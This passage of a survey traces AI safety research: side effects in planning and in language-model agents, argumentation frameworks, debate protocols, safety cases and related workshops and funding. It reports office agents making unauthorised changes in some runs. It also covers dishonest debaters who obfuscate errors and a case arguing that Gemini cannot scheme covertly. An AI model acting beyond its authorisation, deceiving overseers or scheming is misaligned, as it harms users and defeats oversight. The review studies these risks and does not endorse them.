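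The match between fluent side effects and restore is therefore probably a reinvention. All these papers cite Amodei and colleagues, which could have led a reader to Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper, but the reader would have had to look up that paper to find the definition. Relative reachability and AUP are new techniques. Weld and Etzioni's work could not have helped with the choice of baseline, because they assumed that only the agent changes the world, which excludes changes caused by conveyor belts or hungry people.

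Contemporary researchers paid more attention to each other's work. Singh (2017) presented *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes* at a workshop on aligned AI, and both Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues cite the published version. Klassen and colleagues say that these reinforcement learning methods inspired their own. Side effects thus returned to classical planning through machine learning, but few planning researchers studied them even then. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) lists only two papers that studied side effects outside MDPs and similar models, both co-written by Klassen and McIlraith.

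### Side effects of language-model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects in agents that people use for office work. Its benchmark tests 11 frontier models on 201 tasks in simulated office software. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it was still 8.4% on tasks that contained a trap and no ambiguity. The benchmark defines damage by what the user authorised, which is closer to the Michigan group's list of permitted changes than to a general penalty on impact.

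Researchers are still developing general penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Designers therefore don't have to guess the right weight in advance, as they would in the vase example, where β had to exceed 4.

Explicit descriptions of actions have also come back. The Model Context Protocol, a common interface between language models and software tools, lets a supplier label a tool as read-only or destructive (*Small agents should know what their tools do*, 2026). These labels are much cruder than the lists of effects that Weld and Etzioni's planner needed, and they are only advisory. If a supplier mislabels a tool as read-only, an agent that trusts the label may delete a file without recognising the danger.

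## Debate, argumentation and safety cases, 2018 to 2026

Researchers in knowledge representation and alignment have both studied argument, but for different purposes. Knowledge representation researchers wanted a program that could work out which of several conflicting arguments to accept. In alignment, the aim was for competing AI systems to expose each other's mistakes, so that a person could judge answers too complicated to check alone. Alignment researchers made little use of the older work on argument, but they did adopt safety cases from engineers, who write them for nuclear plants and aircraft.

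### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, ignored everything about arguments except which ones attack which. An abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and an attack relation between them. Take three arguments about a holiday:

- a: Bali is the best destination.
- b: Bali is impossible, because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time.
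- c: An express service delivers passports in two weeks.

Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. Nothing attacks c, so a reasoner accepts it and therefore rejects b. Since b was the only argument attacking a, the reasoner accepts a as well.

A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks each of that argument's attackers. The grounded extension, the most cautious of Dung's standards, is built by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adding every argument the set defends, until nothing changes. If the only arguments were one for Bali and one for Alaska, each attacking the other, the grounded extension would be empty. A less cautious standard, the preferred extension, would let the reasoner accept either one, but not both.

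New arguments can overturn old conclusions. If someone adds that the express service has closed, c is defeated, b is accepted again, and the traveller should give up on Bali. Acceptance is therefore non-monotonic, and Dung showed that most major approaches to non-monotonic reasoning are special cases of this theory. The paper led to a large literature on computational argumentation and won a Classic Paper Award from the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2018.

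### AI safety via debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through a contest between two agents in which one's gain is the other's loss. The agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

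In the holiday example, adapted from "AI Safety via Debate", Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice raises the problem with the passport, and Bob replies that there is an express service. The judge never hears about beaches or temperatures. If both agents play as well as possible, one line of argument is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about the best opening move.

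To show how much a weak judge could achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. If one agent proposes an answer x to a question q and H checks it, the judge can settle problems of the form

there is an x such that H(q, x) is true.

These problems form the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the form becomes

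there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ and must also state how many lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range, and after about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Counting the primes one by one would mean testing about 10³⁰ numbers.

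The theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and said that only experiments could show whether debate works with people. In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a wrong digit in advance.

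Later experiments used language, with both people and language models as judges. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in these studies were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they questioned a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But Irving and colleagues had worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines a similar concern using scripted debates that vary the style of reasoning between the evidence and conclusion of each speech while keeping both fixed.

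### Obfuscated arguments and the newer protocols

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a way for a dishonest debater to win, now called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob can run a fast test to show that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of Alice's claims is false. He would have to find a factor to say which one, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The 1995 framework has the same difficulty, because Bob must identify the false step to attack it.

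Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by making Alice write out every step of her reasoning. Bob points to one step that he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater then needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the reasoning. In one example, Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in one of them. If Bob objects, several people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The guarantee for such uncertain judgements holds only if small errors in them do not add up to a large error in the final answer. The team also proved this result in the proof assistant Lean, mainly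 to learn how to use Lean.

Writing out every step is impractical for long arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues therefore proposed a debate in which one debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the other, Bob, only estimates the probability that each is true (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025). Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she is rewarded only if she is right. Suppose one of ten claims is false, neither debater can tell which, and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little from hiding the error.

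The tradeoff is that Alice can lose with a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities would overturn it. The main theorem guarantees an honest Alice a win only if her argument is stable in this sense. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice whether or not her argument is stable. The acknowledgements credit Lean with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof, but an early preprint still had an error in the main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected it.

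*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which the same three researchers co-wrote, simplifies the protocol by letting Bob object that an argument is too sensitive. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 do not support it. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding one that does not. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error among them would overturn her argument, so Bob can object and win at once.

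If Alice has to break down the chosen claim at each of three levels, the lowest level could contain 99³, or about 970,000, claims. Bob's chance of catching a lie in one debate is still at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, and repeating the debate makes detection nearly certain. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and correct answers are guaranteed for every question. The 2025 protocol guaranteed them only on average, and Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only the human judge's answers and no knowledge of how the judge reaches them.

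A mathematical proof is the most sensitive kind of argument, because one false step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove their mathematical claims formally in Lean and leave the rest to debate and human judgement.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, so a theory of oversight should centre on learning rather than complexity theory. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can choose, for reasons of its own, among many arguments that lead to the same correct verdict. A correct verdict therefore does not show that everything else the judge took from the debate was harmless. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes replacing the contest with something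 closer to mediation.

### Debate and computational argumentation

None of the four main papers on debate protocols, from 2018, 2023, 2025 and 2026, cites Dung or any other work on computational argumentation. They cite complexity theory going back to 1981, and Irving and colleagues also cite psychologists on belief bias and a radio programme about competitive debating. Their main ideas came from complexity theory and from programs that learned Go by playing against themselves. Debate probably doesn't reinvent computational argumentation, because it answers a different question. Dung takes the arguments and the attacks between them as given and asks which arguments to accept, whereas the debate papers are about what rules would make an AI system produce honest arguments.

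The two overlap. In 1997 Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor described a game in which a proponent and an opponent take turns attacking each other's arguments. The proponent can always win exactly when the original argument is acceptable under a cautious standard like the grounded extension. The game resembles the tree of arguments in the holiday debate.

Argumentation could define which arguments survive a debate. At present the winner is whoever the judge prefers. If the judge rejects Bali because the passport problem sounds alarming, even though Bob has answered that objection, nothing in the rules marks this as a mistake. A program that calculated the grounded extension of the transcript would flag it. Irving and colleagues also want an unusual rule under which an agent loses if its opponent refutes any one of its points, whereas in an argumentation framework a conclusion can survive if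 a second, unrefuted argument supports it.

However, the basic framework does not account for debaters who want to mislead. Someone has to decide whether c really attacks b, and an invented argument is accepted until someone attacks it. Argumentation researchers have studied strategic behaviour separately. In 2008 Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson asked when agents can gain by hiding arguments, and in 2012 Chiaki Sakama analysed dishonest arguments in debate games. This work could be useful to debate researchers, but it does not address the problem that shaped the newer protocols, in which an honest debater knows an argument is wrong but lacks the computing power to find the error.

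Francesca Toni's group at Imperial College London has combined argumentation with language models. In 2024, Gabriel Freedman, Toni and co-authors introduced argumentative language models, in which a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. The program then calculates the claim's strength with a fixed formula. Under one standard formula, a claim that starts at 0.5, with a supporting argument of strength 0.8 and an attacking argument of strength 0.6, ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so the program accepts it. A user who thinks the attacking argument is stronger can raise its strength to 0.9. The claim's strength then falls to 0.45, and the program rejects it.

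The user can therefore see why the program reached its verdict and contest it, which is difficult with an ordinary chatbot. But the language model supplies both the arguments and their initial strengths, so a biased model can produce a biased result even when the calculation is transparent. The model also argues both sides, with no opponent trained to expose its errors. In the group's work on "visual debates", two players do compete, choosing features of an image that support or oppose a classifier's decision, but the aim is to explain the classifier rather than to supervise a more capable system.

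### How safety cases reached frontier AI

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. In an example based on *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the claim might be that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The evidence would be the model's results on a set of test tasks, and the argument would explain why a model that fails those tasks would also fail at the real attack.

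Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher at City St George's, University of London, had already helped write templates for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose 1988 report covered assurance for expert systems, developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. It requires the writer of a safety case to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. A defeater works much like an attack in an argumentation framework, because answering it restores the original claim. In 2024 Bloomfield, Rushby and co-authors used answer set programming, a knowledge representation language, to check safety cases for logical consistency and unanswered doubts.

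Safety cases became a topic in frontier AI in 2024. Joshua Clymer and co-authors, and later Marie Buhl and co-authors, proposed them for advanced models, pointing to their use in other industries as justification. The UK AI Security Institute started a research agenda on them the same year. Its researchers then wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and a sketch of a safety case for models that developers control through monitoring and other restrictions. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies. Unlike the debate papers, this work cites the tradition it draws on.

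Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the original debate paper at OpenAI and later worked at the UK AI Security Institute, where Buhl, Irving and others wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. It makes four main claims: training has made the agent good at debate, an agent that is good at debate is mostly honest, the agent will stay honest during use, and its work can tolerate occasional errors. The theorems about debate support only the second claim, and only if their assumptions hold for real models and judges.

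### Criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" from other industries but neglected much of the method. The success of safety cases in those industries is a reason to use them for AI only if AI researchers also adopt the methods that made them work.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that safety cases for frontier AI start too late, since most argue only that a finished model showed no dangerous behaviour before release. In aviation, engineers build a safety case throughout design, testing and use, because an aircraft's safety depends on decisions made at every stage. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases for AI to cover earlier decisions too, such as changes to training that would limit dangerous knowledge of weapons. In the institute's cyberattack template,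 they also found a claim that rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence is sufficient. They also criticise the proposal to review each safety case alongside a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. The UK Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases.

The point about timing is persuasive, but an AI developer may be less able to act on it than an aircraft manufacturer. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers design conventional systems to a specification, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A record of careful training decisions is therefore weaker evidence about a language model than a record of careful design is about an engine. Many companies also build products on models that another company can update without notice, so the system in use may not be the one that passed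 the assessment.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries instead that writing safety cases is bad for clear thinking, and he thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Safety engineers call a version of this problem "paper safety", where a document defends a decision that somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development.

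### An external review of Google DeepMind's case

One remedy for self-serving arguments is to have outsiders examine them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months applying Assurance 2.0 to a case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025. The case concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the developer's intentions, and its argument has a simple form:

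1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled person and an understanding of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Because the conclusion follows from the premises, the reviewers examined the premises and definitions. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own thresholds, such as losses of more than $1 billion. It was unclear whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

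The most serious problem was in the first premise. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. The reviewers found little evidence for this and two counterexamples to it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents that required no stealth. They show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, though not that Gemini could scheme successfully. The premise remains unsupported until DeepMind answers these counterexamples.

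The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning more explicitly than most developers do, and they could not have done the review without that openness. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They tried to measure how strongly each piece of evidence supported its claim, using a method from Bloomfield and Rushby. Two of them found that the exercise helped their own thinking, but the resulting numbers were not directly useful. Counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion, were more helpful. They resemble the risk cases that the Ministry of Defence had rejected.

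The reviewers' last concern was how long the safety case would remain valid. Its argument may depend on the model lacking an understanding of its own situation, but that understanding makes a model more useful, so developers have commercial reasons to improve it. The reviewers therefore wanted such a case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

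## Workshops and funding programmes, 2000 to 2026

The main workshops that joined formal methods with AI fall into two periods, 2000 to 2004 and 2018 onward. Workshops and shared grants give researchers a chance to discover overlaps between their fields. For example, researchers on AI debate and researchers on computational argumentation both study arguments but hardly cite each other.

### NASA's workshops on software agents

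The FAABS workshops (Formal Approaches to Agent-Based Systems) grew out of work at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where engineers were building a group of software agents to automate satellite ground operations. The engineers ran into race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order in which events happen. According to the preface to the first proceedings (Rash, Rouff and colleagues, 2001), they then wrote a formal model of the messages between the agents to look for more errors, and this worked so well that they decided to hold a workshop on the subject.

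The first workshop on Formal Approaches to Agent-Based Systems (FAABS) took place in Greenbelt, Maryland, in April 2000. NASA paid for it, with support from the Naval Research Laboratory and DARPA, the US military's research agency. So many people wanted to come that the organisers allowed only one author per paper to attend. The proceedings, published under the same title, contain 22 full papers and 13 posters.

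Most of the speakers worked on logic, planning or verification, but the programme also covered learning. *1. FAABS 2000*, the workshop's page in the online computer science bibliography dblp, lists a talk by Diana Gordon on adaptive agents, a poster on machine learning for logic-based agents, and a panel on empirical versus formal methods. Sheila McIlraith, who later helped invent reward machines and worked on side effects, spoke about modelling web agents. Michael Fisher, who later worked on verifying the ethical choices of drones, presented a way to run an agent directly from its specification.

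FAABS workshops followed in 2002 and 2004. The contents page from NASA (2004) includes papers on checking embedded adaptive systems and on making abstract norms concrete for institutions made up of agents. dblp lists no fourth workshop.

### The series that began in 2018

The next group of workshops started soon after the first verifiers for image classifiers and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. Very different conferences hosted them: AAAI and IJCAI (all of AI), ICML and ICLR (machine learning), CAV (verification), SAFECOMP (safety engineering) and FLoC, which brings together several logic conferences.

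| Series | Host | First and latest year | Field of the organisers or host | Typical topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAABS | None | 2000, 2004 | Software agents, formal methods | Model checking of agents, agent languages |
| WAISE | SAFECOMP | 2018, 2026 | Safety engineering | Safety engineering for AI |
| FoMLAS | CAV | 2018, 2023 | Formal methods | Verification of systems with learned parts |
| SafeAI | AAAI | 2019, 2023 | Safety engineering, verification, existential risk | Robustness, assurance, some alignment |
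| AISafety | IJCAI | 2019, 2024 | Much the same as SafeAI | Much the same as SafeAI |
| WOLVERINE | FLoC (2022) | 2022, 2023 | Logic, verification | Open problems in verifying networks |
| Formal Verification of Machine Learning | ICML | 2022, 2023 | Machine learning | Verification and repair of networks |
| SAIV | CAV or FLoC | 2024, 2026 | Formal methods | Verification of AI, AI for verification |
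| VerifAI | ICLR | 2025, 2026 | Program synthesis, language models | Language models for code and proofs |

SAFECOMP lists the 2026 edition of WAISE as the ninth, which puts the first in 2018. WAISE is the only workshop series that began in 2018 or 2019 and still runs under its original name.

### Safety workshops at AAAI and IJCAI

SafeAI and AISafety had the most varied organisers. SafeAI's *AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2019) had editors from a French technology institute, the aerospace company Lockheed Martin and three universities. One editor, Xiaowei Huang, had developed an early method for checking the robustness of image classifiers. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was a co-organiser. Its news item *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) describes the workshops as a way to "embed safety in the wider field" and give safety researchers somewhere to publish.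 By 2023 the organisers also included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York.

The programmes were just as varied, and few other events covered so many subjects that usually appear in separate literatures. The 2019 workshop included a paper by Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein on side effects in planning and an invited talk on the mathematics of value alignment (dblp, *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*). The 2023 workshop included papers on learning rewards from several human teachers, safety cases for medical devices, and formal verification of decision trees (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*). Stuart Russell took part in a panel on artificial general intelligence and alignment.

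Neither series lasted. SafeAI received 48 submissions for its fifth edition in 2023, and the call for papers on its website is for that edition (SafeAI, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). AISafety merged with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning for its 2023 meeting. Bettina Könighofer, one of the inventors of shields, co-edited the joint proceedings (AISafety-SafeRL, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023*, 2023). In 2024 AISafety ran on its own again, received 11 submissions and accepted 8 papers (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, 2024). None of the eight titles mentions logic, formal verification or alignment.

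AISafety does not appear in IJCAI's published workshop lists for 2025 or 2026. Interest in the subject had not disappeared, since four workshops on the 2026 list had "safe" or "safety" in their titles, up from none in 2025. IJCAI advertised one of these, on robots and other physical systems, with topics that included shields, runtime verification, alignment, interpretability and the monitoring of untrusted models. This is close to AISafety's mix of topics, but the new workshop was in its first edition and had no returning audience.

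### From FoMLAS to the Symposium on AI Verification

The verification researchers kept their workshop series going by merging workshops. FoMLAS, on formal methods for autonomous systems with learned components, met alongside CAV every year from 2018, according to its *Editor's Preface*, and grew to two days in 2022. Its organisers mostly came from within the field. *4th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS)* lists the 2021 organisers as Albarghouthi, Katz and Narodytska, who all worked on verification or automated reasoning. Katz had led the work on Reluplex, and Albarghouthi had written a textbook on verifying neural networks.

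WOLVERINE, a smaller workshop with more time for conversation, began at FLoC in 2022. It aimed to start collaborations between formal methods and machine learning researchers, who discussed open problems at round tables after the talks. The 2023 meeting, described in WOLVERINE's *Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks*, drew about 30 people to each session. It took place in Paris on the first day of FoMLAS, so the two workshops competed for some of the same people.

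They then combined as the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV). The preface to the 2025 proceedings describes SAIV as the successor to both and calls that year's meeting the eighth, including the six FoMLAS workshops. The publisher's description of the 2026 proceedings, *AI Verification*, calls that year's symposium the third, leaving out the workshops. The 2026 meeting received 34 submissions and published 17 full papers and 4 competition contributions. It is still a small meeting, although the field has its own annual contest, VNN-COMP.

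At ICML, the workshop on formal verification of machine learning gave verification researchers a machine learning audience for two years. ICML lists a 2022 paper by Stanley Bak and Dung Tran on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex had checked individual recommendations from these networks. Bak and Tran examined what happens when aircraft follow the recommendations, and found the system unsafe. The *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning* had eight invited speakers. At ICLR, the workshop organisers listed in *VerifAI-2*, by Lee, Shah and colleagues, include Armando Solar-Lezama, a specialist in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications.

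The host conferences have also begun to change. FMCAD 2026, a conference on formal methods in computer-aided design, explicitly included verification of AI systems and the use of AI in verification. An AAAI workshop on formal methods in January 2026 accepted papers that had already appeared at verification or machine learning conferences. This rule is sensible because researchers gain little from presenting new work at a workshop their colleagues do not follow.

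### Where knowledge representation fits in

Knowledge representation researchers had fewer such events. SAIV's *2nd CfP* (2026) invited them by name, in a track for papers based on submissions to one of four conferences, including KR, the field's main conference. Other meetings were more about reasoning than safety. IJCAI's 2026 programme included a half-day workshop on logical and symbolic reasoning in language models and a full-day workshop, NILA, on neuro-symbolic agents. NILA's listed topics include learning symbols from raw data, which would help with the old problem of who supplies the symbols that shields and restraining bolts use in their rules. But a language model that reasons well over symbols is not necessarily safe, and neither workshop had safety in its title.

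Small residential meetings have brought in roboticists. The Dagstuhl centre hosted "Machine Learning and Model Checking Join Forces" in March 2018 and another seminar in September 2024, whose participants it describes as experts from AI, formal methods and robotics. Shonan, a similar centre in Japan, hosted a meeting in October 2023. *Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI-based Autonomous Systems* (Hasuo, Johnsen and Leucker, 2023) introduces that meeting with the problem that nobody explicitly programs learned components. By March 2026, the subject at Shonan had become the use of language models to help test and verify systems with learned components (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026, *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*).

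### Lasting contacts

A few people appear repeatedly in these records. Alessio Lomuscio appears in both periods. He presented work on model checking groups of agents at FAABS in 2004 and served on the programme committees of SafeAI in 2023 and AISafety in 2024. Huang helped to organise both of these later series from 2019 until they ended. Saisubramanian had papers at SafeAI in 2019 and 2023 and attended a federal workshop on safe AI in 2025. All three had already worked on formal models of agents or networks, so the workshops may have given existing researchers a place to meet without bringing new people into the field.

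Attendance records are weak evidence of engagement. A programme lists a paper's authors but not which of them attended, and a committee member may have only reviewed papers from home. Someone can also attend a talk on alignment without learning anything from it. McIlraith's talk at FAABS preceded the first paper on reward machines by 18 years, and the programme contains no evidence of a connection.

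People who know both fields still describe a gap between them. Caterina Urban, a verification researcher, writes in a talk abstract that research on verifying machine learning has mostly progressed with "minimal dialogue" with the machine learning community, which often undervalues it (Urban, in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning*). The organisers of AIPV, a 2026 event on AI, proof and verification, consider the gap partly cultural. The two sides have different benchmarks, ways of judging results and publication habits. Urban's description is too strong for the verification of small networks, since the winning tool at VNN-COMP came out of machine learning research, but it fits alignment better.

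The shared term "verification" can obscure the separation between the formal methods and machine learning safety communities. In May 2026 two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* in San Francisco, where "verification" meant letting outsiders confirm a developer's claims, for example through special hardware. The organisers said that participants worked in machine learning, cryptography, systems and hardware security, and did not mention formal methods.

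### Early funding

Alignment funders supported formal methods work soon after the 2015 research priorities were published. The Future of Life Institute funded Kumar and Fallenstein's work in the HOL proof assistant, which concerned toy self-modifying agents, not the neural networks that most laboratories were training.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme supported research on verifying systems with learned components, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) credits it with a "pivotal role" in the field. The report says that verification methods are orders of magnitude behind current perception models and cannot feasibly be scaled up to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It recommends a new engineering discipline in which machine learning researchers think about whole systems and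 safety engineers account for the peculiarities of learning.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme meant to create a new research community. It offered $20 million over two years, for about nine projects a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. The larger projects had to include experiments on a real system with learned components.

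NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and Good Ventures, a closely linked foundation. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned total, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The usual funder of alignment research was therefore helping to fund fields that had had little to do with it.

The call combined ideas from several of these fields. Applicants had to:

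- state in plain English what safety meant for the whole system;
- name the assumptions about the environment under which it would hold;
- provide a technique for establishing how far the system met that standard;
- test the technique rigorously.

The first two requirements resemble the conditional guarantees that Russell and colleagues described in 2015. But NSF also accepted empirical evidence, because it thought verifying a learned component for all possible inputs might be impossible. Its examples of undesirable behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes misalignment. It also suggested reverse-engineering learned models to find faults that testing would miss.

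NSF would not fund research on securing systems against adversaries, although adversarial examples had first brought verification and machine learning researchers together.

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. A University of Pennsylvania project combined reinforcement learning, formal methods, learning theory and robotics. Another, at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University, was about measuring and verifying the safety of autonomous systems. A Princeton team planned a supervisor that would monitor a robot and step in when necessary, much like a shield. Only two projects were clearly about generative AI. Researchers at Harvard proposed mathematical assurances for systems like ChatGPT, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois proposed algorithms for checking and enforcing constraints on what a model generates. Most of the others dealt with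 robots, vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning.

### What happened when the grantees met

Rajeev Alur, who has worked on both verification and reward design, organised a one-day workshop in Philadelphia for the grantees on February 26, 2025. Its report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), states that most of the funded investigators had "their roots in control theory, cyber-physical systems, or formal methods". The programme had therefore mainly funded specialists in these fields to study learning. To widen the discussion, the organisers also invited researchers in machine learning theory and natural language processing.

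About 80 people took part, including Saisubramanian, Osbert Bastani, who had worked on robustness in 2016, and Huan Zhang, whose methods underlie the leading network verifier. Almost all worked at universities, and the rest came from NSF, NASA, IBM and Galois, a formal methods company. The list includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or an independent alignment organisation. The companies training the largest models were therefore not there to respond to the report's claim that industry gives safety a lower priority because its value is hard to turn into money.

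The participants could not settle on one definition of safety. Suggestions ranged from precise rules, such as a car never exceeding the speed limit, to "bad things do not happen". The participants grouped the definitions by whether they concerned the system's state, adversaries or people. A system that meets the first two kinds of definition can still seem unsafe to its users, for instance if it gives correct answers for the wrong reasons. The participants did agree that context matters, since a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of somebody who needs care.

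This made specification a priority for further research. Participants wanted languages that could combine absolute rules with statistical ones and express vaguer requirements, such as whether people perceive a system as safe. They also worried that if an analysis exaggerates the worst case, a system designed around it may be so cautious that it becomes less safe.

The report identifies four communities whose ideas AI safety needs: human-AI interaction, machine learning theory, foundation models and formal methods. Knowledge representation is not among them, although the report recommends combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. It also says that researchers from different communities are "just beginning" to address the problem. The first FAABS had taken place 25 years earlier, and an outsider could reasonably conclude that the earlier meetings had little lasting effect.

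NSF has archived the call, whose second and last deadline was in January 2024. In 2026, NSF and DARPA were preparing a new programme, AI Forge. A company called Granted, which advises grant applicants, describes the programme as funding projects of $750,000 to $3 million on interpretability, control and robustness to adversaries. These subjects overlap with verification, but Granted does not mention combining automated reasoning with learning. Britain's research agency ARIA went further in combining the two with its programme on guaranteed safe AI.

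### The GRAINS workshop

The GRAINS workshop of August 13, 2026 approached formal methods as a matter of national security. Its discussion paper was *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026), from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory. The organisers asked participants whom they trusted to build rigorous security guarantees, who or what was obstructing this work, and which designs could withstand failures of AI in equipment such as industrial control systems. They wanted participants to compare approaches from before and after 2022 and to produce action plans with named owners.

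The organisers argued for formal methods by contrasting "nondeterministic" AI with "deterministic" formal methods, which might set guaranteed limits on what AI can do. The conclusion is reasonable, but the contrast is misleading. Model checkers routinely handle nondeterministic systems, and a shield works whether or not its agent is predictable. A language model that always gave the same answer to the same question would still be hard to verify, because it is large and nobody has a complete specification of a good answer.

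## What citations and research agendas show

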